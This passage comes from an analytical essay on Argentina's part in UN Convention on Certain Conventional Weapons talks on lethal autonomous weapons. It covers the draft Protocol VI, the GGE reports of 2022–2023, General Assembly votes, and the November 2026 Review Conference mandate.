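The Chile–Mexico text was weaker than the draft protocol in other respects. It banned only development and use, not possession or transfer, and it did not provide for annual meetings or national reports. But it was stricter on weapons reviews, because reviewers would have had to refuse authorisation whenever they had "less than full certainty" about a weapon's characteristics. Few reviewers could be completely certain about a complex weapon, least of all in the importing countries Argentina was concerned about.

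Treaty supporters had at least two texts to choose from, and Pakistan added a proposal for a legal instrument. A single text might have made their case clearer, but it would not have removed the objections to a binding treaty, which applied to every proposal.

### The July session and the 2022 report

The second session, on 25–29 July, was formal from the start. The Philippines, speaking for the sponsors of the draft protocol, said the GGE had enough material to begin negotiations. But the group spent only the first two days on the proposals, which numbered ten by the end. It began work on its report on the second day, and Russia used much of the time to raise procedural objections, especially to the presence of campaign groups. Cuba and India sometimes supported Russia.

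Damico had submitted a draft report before the session. According to SIPRI, his first draft set out possible limits on the design and use of autonomous weapons, explained what human involvement international humanitarian law requires, and addressed states' responsibility for unlawful acts. Delegations discussed it intensely but mostly constructively.

The report, adopted on 29 July and then published by the United Nations, no longer covers the first two subjects. Paragraph 19 still covers the third, but mostly by restating the general rule, which already applied to every weapon, that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts. Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, called the result "hollowed out", and a comparison with the draft largely supports this.

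Paragraph 17 lists what delegations had proposed:

- binding instruments under the CCW;
- a non-binding instrument;
- clarity on how to implement existing obligations;
- prohibitions and regulations based on IHL;
- no further legal measures.

Several delegations had wanted the report to record that a majority supported a binding instrument. The list gives no numbers, so a reader cannot tell that one option had far more support than another. It also includes doing nothing as an option, so opponents of a treaty could accept the list without conceding anything.

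Paragraph 20 recommends that the GGE continue and "intensify the consideration of proposals", but otherwise repeats the existing mandate. The roadmap had called for negotiations, and Argentina had wanted them in 2023. In November 2022 the CCW's parties adopted the recommendation and gave the group ten days for 2023. In July most participants had asked for twenty days, but Russia had insisted on ten.

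Russia deserves much of the blame for the thin report. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) said that Russia "effectively vetoed any progress". SIPRI gives a more balanced account, noting that Cuba and, to some extent, India also criticised most of the draft. But even if Russia had been more cooperative, treaty negotiations would probably not have started. The United States and its partners accepted that a two-tier approach could be compatible with their own principles but objected to making it binding, and their objection alone could have prevented consensus.

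Argentina and its partners had also submitted their draft as a working paper for the GGE, not as a formal proposal under Article 8 of the convention, which a majority could have taken forward. This was reasonable if they wanted the military powers to join, but it left them relying on persuasion and let those powers block the draft.

Some European states still defended the CCW. During the July session, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and four others proposed language calling it the "appropriate forum" for the subject. Article 36 complained that the proposal took up half a day and failed to win American support. It also doubted that Brazil would want to chair the group again, but Damico returned as chair in 2023.

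### The Belén Communiqué

Costa Rica held a regional conference on autonomous weapons in San José on 23–24 February 2023. The resulting Belén Communiqué called for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument and committed the participants to work together towards one. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* names Argentina among 29 Latin American and Caribbean states that took part. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported more than thirty endorsements, and Moyes (2023), in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, counted 33. All three accounts come from campaigners, who had an interest in reporting a high number, but even the lowest figure is more than twice the number of states that ever sponsored the draft protocol.

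Costa Rica organised the conference and led the diplomacy around it, and Argentina took part. The communiqué supported the same aim as the roadmap but, as Moyes pointed out, set no specific route towards it. It also brought in Caribbean states that were not represented in the CCW and made it more normal to work on the subject outside the CCW. This gave Argentina useful support, but it also began an alternative to the CCW protocol that Argentina had specifically asked for.

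### The revised protocol and the 2023 sessions

The GGE met again on 6–10 March and 15–19 May 2023, and this time it adopted its agenda on the first day. It received five new papers for March. Austria, Pakistan and Palestine each submitted one, and Russia submitted one describing its armed forces' policy on weapons with artificial intelligence. In the fifth, the US-led group turned its principles into draft articles with "prohibitions and other regulatory measures". The articles looked more like a treaty, but they spelled out what existing IHL required and were not meant to create new law. Poland later joined the sponsors.

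The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that in March the states behind the draft protocol reaffirmed their support for legal rules. Palestine asked delegates to imagine not knowing which country they represented, or whether it produced or imported weapons. Argentina's argument about reviews had relied on the same difference between producers and importers. The United States replied that states should "trust the process". After ten years of talks, treaty supporters had good reason to find this unconvincing.

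The group then submitted a revised text, the "Draft Protocol on Autonomous Weapon Systems (Protocol VI)" (CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.6). UNODA lists fourteen sponsors: Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. All eleven sponsors from 2022 remained, and Colombia, Palestine and Peru joined them, a modest gain so soon after the Belén conference. Chile, which had attended the conference, did not sponsor the draft, and neither did Mexico.

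The sponsors also seem to have submitted the revised protocol late. The chair's draft report of 6 May, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), lists the other five papers but not the protocol. The protocol appears only in the list attached to the final version, the Group's *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023). If the sponsors submitted it after 6 May, delegations had at most a few days to study it before the last session.

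### What the 2023 report kept

The final report, adopted on 19 May, has more content than the one from 2022, but much less than the chair proposed.

| Subject | Chair's draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that, once activated, identify, select, track and attack targets without further human intervention | No description, except that one should allow for future technology |
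| Weapons ruled out | No deployment or use if the effects cannot be anticipated and controlled as IHL requires | No use if the weapon cannot be used in compliance with IHL |
| Targets, duration and area | Measures to limit them "where appropriate", including self-destruct mechanisms | States should limit them if necessary |
| Predictability | Measures to make systems sufficiently predictable and explainable | Not mentioned |
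| Human role | Those responsible must be able to interrupt or disable the system where feasible | Control is necessary, but the text does not say by whom |
| Incidents | Mechanisms to report and investigate possible violations | Not mentioned |
| Next mandate | Develop "a single set of measures" | Left to the parties' meeting in November |

Even the chair's draft would not have started treaty negotiations. It listed measures based on international humanitarian law, with qualifications such as "where feasible", and the final text omitted much of its specific content.

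Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, called the report's main rule circular because it only forbids states to use weapons that they cannot use lawfully. The criticism is fair, since existing law already forbids this. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, wrote that a state which finds a weapon unlawful in a review is not required to refrain from developing or using it. This is accurate about development but not about use, because the report says that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The ICRC (2023) was more hopeful that the report's "non-binding prohibitions and limitations" could become the basis for new rules, though these would have to be more specific.

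Little, if anything, in the report can be traced to the protocol alone. The report does not ban possession or transfer, and it does not require meaningful human control. Its limits on targets, duration and area resemble those in the group's roadmap, but other states had proposed similar ones. It also encourages states to voluntarily share good practices on weapons reviews, as both Argentina and the 2022 draft had proposed. This was one of Argentina's least controversial ideas and did not require a treaty.

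Since the GGE decides by consensus, Argentina and its partners could have blocked the report, but they let it pass. Moyes suspected that Russia and the United States had allowed a little substance to keep treaty supporters in the CCW, because complete failure would have made negotiations elsewhere more likely. This is a guess about their motives, but it is plausible, since a small gain each year gave the sponsors a reason to stay even though it brought them no closer to a negotiating mandate.

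The parties met again in November 2023, and Argentina's ambassador, Federico Villegas, chaired the meeting. Reaching Critical Will reported that the debate was again informal. Costa Rica spoke for the CCW parties that had joined the Belén Communiqué or a similar Ibero-American statement. It said that a CCW protocol, the only route proposed in the 2022 roadmap, was one way to achieve a treaty.

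## Argentina's later distance from the treaty group and the talks up to November 2026

Javier Milei became president of Argentina on 10 December 2023, a few weeks after the country's ambassador chaired the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. In 2024, the new government still cited the draft protocol as Argentina's own work. But by the end of 2025, Argentina had stopped voting with most of its former partners, and it has not publicly explained why.

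### The reply of May 2024

In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Argentina's reply, dated 24 May 2024 and included in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), is the new government's fullest statement on these weapons.

Most of it continues earlier policy. Argentina still favoured a two-tier approach, with meaningful human control over "critical functions" as the general principle for regulation. It called the CCW the appropriate forum, partly because the states with the most advanced technology belong to it, but accepted that discussion elsewhere could help. It also returned to weapons reviews, this time asking for stricter requirements, shared assessment criteria, and technology transfer to countries that lack the means to test what they buy. This addresses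 the importers' problem better than the draft protocol did. Argentina's call for export controls that also cover "intangible technologies", presumably software and know-how, was new.

In its reply, Argentina also takes credit for the draft protocol. It counts thirteen original sponsors, two more than the official 2022 text, because it includes Palestine and Peru, which sponsored only the revised version. It adds that Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic had since joined. Argentina could easily have left out these details, which suggests that it did not want to disown the draft.

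Two passages point the other way. In the first, Argentina said that no measure should limit or deny states' right to "access, develop, research, acquire, produce, transfer or use autonomous technologies". The draft protocol had protected only peaceful uses of artificial intelligence, but this passage omits the word "peaceful". Read literally, it would rule out any ban on autonomous weapons. Argentina probably did not mean that, since it accepts in the same reply that some systems may be prohibited, but a state that dislikes a particular ban could quote the passage.

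The second passage is the last paragraph, which says that regulation should include political declarations, codes of conduct, programming benchmarks and shared military doctrines as well as binding instruments. The 2022 roadmap added that voluntary measures cannot replace international rules, but this paragraph does not. Argentina also did not repeat its 2022 request for treaty negotiations.

Twelve of the revised draft's fourteen sponsors sent the Secretary-General a joint reply, together with Chile and the Dominican Republic. Argentina and Uruguay were the two sponsors that did not sign. Uruguay had made no comparable change of policy, so a missing signature is weak evidence of one. Argentina's absence is slightly more telling because its separate reply did not prevent it from signing the joint one. Costa Rica, Guatemala, the Philippines and Sierra Leone each did both.

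Argentina does appear on another joint reply in the same report, from 22 Ibero-American states, which calls for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument. But the reply is the text of a communiqué from a March 2023 summit, when the previous government was in office, so it is weak evidence of what Milei's government wanted.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly then votes on them. The record of Argentina's votes on the autonomous weapons resolutions is incomplete, but it shows a clear change.

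| Vote | Result | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 for | Unclear |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 for | For |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Abstained |
| First Committee, 2026 | 163 for | Unclear |

The first vote took place under the previous government. According to the *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), only Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and Argentina almost certainly voted in favour. The full Assembly's vote came twelve days after Milei took office. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the totals for that vote and for the one a year later, when Argentina voted yes. The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution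 on autonomous weapons*.

Argentina's abstention in 2025 is the firmest evidence of a shift. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Argentina as abstaining with China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

The resolution called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The 2024 resolution had set up informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The new one only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) shows that this disappointed the campaigners. Argentina had voted for the 2024 resolution, which moved some of the discussion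 outside the CCW, but abstained on the new one, which was mostly about finishing the CCW's own work.

The reference to future negotiations may have been the problem. In the full Assembly, the paragraph containing it received 138 votes, fewer than any other paragraph that states voted on separately. In the First Committee, Israel objected to "prejudgment language" implying that the CCW talks would lead to a legal framework, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025). But China said it wanted a binding treaty and abstained because the resolution ignored lethality, which in its view made the subject too broad. So an abstention alone does not show that Argentina had turned against a treaty.

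Argentina does not seem to have given its reasons. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the delegations that explained their votes on the resolution, and Argentina is not among them, though it may have belonged to a group for which the United Kingdom spoke. Argentina did explain its position on at least five other resolutions that year, including those on the Arms Trade Treaty and on landmines.

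### The 2025 paper on military AI

The other main document from Milei's government is a 2025 submission on military AI in general, a subject on which the General Assembly had also asked for views. In it, Argentina described AI as a legitimate tool for defence, especially in non-lethal work such as logistics, intelligence processing, cyber defence and training. It also listed dangers, including a lower threshold for using force, less time for human decisions, undetected bias, and the spread of autonomous systems to armed groups.

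The paper then sets out principles for any future rules. States should avoid "general or premature regulations" that could restrict the development of legitimate defensive technologies. They should also distinguish lethal from non-lethal uses and guarantee meaningful human control as "an essential operational and normative condition".

The paper's warning about premature regulation is not necessarily a rejection of a treaty on autonomous weapons, although opponents of negotiations have long called them premature. The paper covers everything from supply software to targeting, and a narrow treaty on weapons that select and attack targets would not be a "general" regulation of military AI. All three principles are consistent with supporting the draft protocol. However, the paper does not mention the CCW or the protocol, and its discussion of international rules refers to "shared norms for the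 responsible use of AI", which suggests something less binding than a treaty.

Argentina was similarly cautious in its votes on AI that December. It abstained on the military AI resolution, which Israel and the United States opposed. It voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, as did France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. That vote seems inconsistent with a paper that calls human control essential, though Argentina may have objected to another part of the resolution.

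### Possible reasons for the shift

The obvious explanation is that Milei has aligned Argentina's foreign policy closely with the United States and Israel. Other votes from the same session support this. In the full Assembly, 173 states supported a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and only Argentina, Israel and the United States opposed it. The official UN record of the First Committee shows that Argentina also voted with Israel, Paraguay and the United States against a text on security in the Mediterranean, a region where Argentina has little direct interest.

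Argentina's shift also coincided with a change in the US position. Argentina still voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in December 2024, a year after Milei took office, so the change of government alone does not explain the shift. Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January 2025. That year the United States, which had not been among the five opponents in November 2023, voted against the resolution, and Argentina stopped supporting it.

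But Argentina abstained on autonomous weapons and on military AI, where the United States and Israel voted no. It was also the only state to abstain on a resolution about transparency in outer space, which both of them opposed. A wish to align with them may have led Argentina to end its support without going as far as voting no, perhaps because it had earlier sponsored the protocol. These are inferences from the voting pattern, because no Argentine official is on record giving a reason.

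Argentina's concern about protecting its access to technology is better documented, since it appears in both submissions. Such a concern could make a government wary of any binding rule. But Argentina expressed it in May 2024 and voted yes seven months later, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

Milei's government has also distanced itself from other UN agreements. According to the 2025 paper, Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration that UN members adopted in September 2024. A state with that attitude might abstain without a settled view on the weapons. But this explanation has the same weakness, because Argentina rejected the Pact before it voted for the 2024 resolution.

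A preference for the CCW over the General Assembly is the weakest explanation for Argentina's later distance from the treaty group. Argentina had called the CCW the appropriate forum, and Russia used a similar argument against the 2025 resolution. But Argentina had supported an earlier resolution that did more than the 2025 one to move the subject to New York.

### The rolling text

While Argentina's position was changing, the GGE was drafting its own text. In November 2023 the CCW's parties had given it a mandate until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and from 2024 presented a "rolling text", a working draft that it revised from session to session.

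Like draft Protocol VI, the rolling text takes the two-tier approach. Stop Killer Robots said in 2025 that states had also found common ground on "many of the key elements of meaningful human control", which the draft protocol had made a legal duty. Campaigners had an interest in making agreement look close, but the claim is plausible after two years of drafting.

The GGE's elements and the draft protocol differ in scope and legal force. The GGE's mandate covers "lethal" systems, so a weapon designed only to destroy radars or vehicles is easier to exclude from its text than from the draft protocol. More importantly, the protocol would have bound the states that joined it, whereas the elements could have ended up in a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct. Leaving their final form open helped the work continue, because states that opposed a treaty could help draft the elements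 without conceding that there would be one.

In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states, which said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the rolling text. Argentina was not among them. In November, 44 states submitted the statement as a working paper. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 46 supporters by the end of 2025, combining the two lists.

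At the March 2026 session, 26 more countries backed negotiations on this basis, many of them through a statement by the African Group. By 4 September the total was 76, including 70 parties to the CCW. Argentina, which had once helped to write a treaty text, was no longer prominent in the discussion. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the campaign, lists 25 countries that spoke at least five times in March, including Colombia, Mexico and Panama but not Argentina.

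The GGE finished its work on Saturday 5 September 2026, a day late. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, which the AFP report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The 76 states had expressed support for versions written before the last session began, so the count of 76 does not measure support for the final wording.

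Seventy parties are also more than half of the convention's 128, enough to demand a conference under Article 8. Argentina and its partners had not tried this in 2022. But states that support a text as a basis for talks may not agree to force a conference on the military powers. Brazil's updated statement, on behalf of 47 states, still promised to work towards "a consensus outcome".

### The Review Conference of November 2026

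The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. It had to decide what would follow the GGE's mandate, and treaty supporters wanted it to authorise negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). It is unclear whether Argentina was one of them.

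Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for states to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Of the seven, only Panama had sponsored the draft protocol. Leadership of the treaty effort had largely passed to states outside Argentina's old group, and several of those states had signed the paper by 23 delegations in 2022.

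Russia's objections were the main obstacle, and they had changed little since 2022. In November 2025 Russia had repeated in the First Committee that existing law was enough, adding that autonomous systems could perform better than a human operator and make errors less likely. It regarded any reference to future negotiations as an attempt to rewrite the GGE's mandate and decide the result in advance.

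Accounts differ on how much responsibility the United States shares for the weak result. Bot Mutiny and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasise Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) holds both countries responsible. AFP's report, published in The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), describes both as reluctant to be constrained. Russia could have blocked a negotiating mandate alone, since one objection was enough, but American reluctance would have made it easier for Russia to hold out.

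The talks ran through the night and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate". The GGE's 2021 mandate had also used "elaborate", and Argentina and its partners had responded with a complete draft treaty, so the choice of verb matters less than it might seem. The mandates differed in what states were supposed to produce.

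| Mandate | Task | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | To "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Open |
| November 2023 | To formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" | Open, "without prejudging its nature" |
| November 2026 | "To elaborate by consensus" an instrument | Open, for the expert group to recommend |

The new mandate runs until 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, the states could not agree to start negotiating a new protocol and left the expert group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding. Thoni expected the work to settle which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which states could allow but regulate, as in the two-tier approach.

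Some reports describe the decision as a collapse of the talks and others as an open path towards a pact, and both descriptions have some basis. States had not previously agreed in the CCW to draw up an instrument on these weapons, so the mandate goes further than the one from 2023. But the group must still decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028 just as easily as Russia blocked negotiations in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing because the technology was advancing faster than the talks.

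Searches found no statement by Argentina at the conference. As a party to the convention, Argentina could have blocked the mandate. Its choice not to is little evidence of its position, because Austria and Russia, which wanted opposite outcomes, did not block it either.
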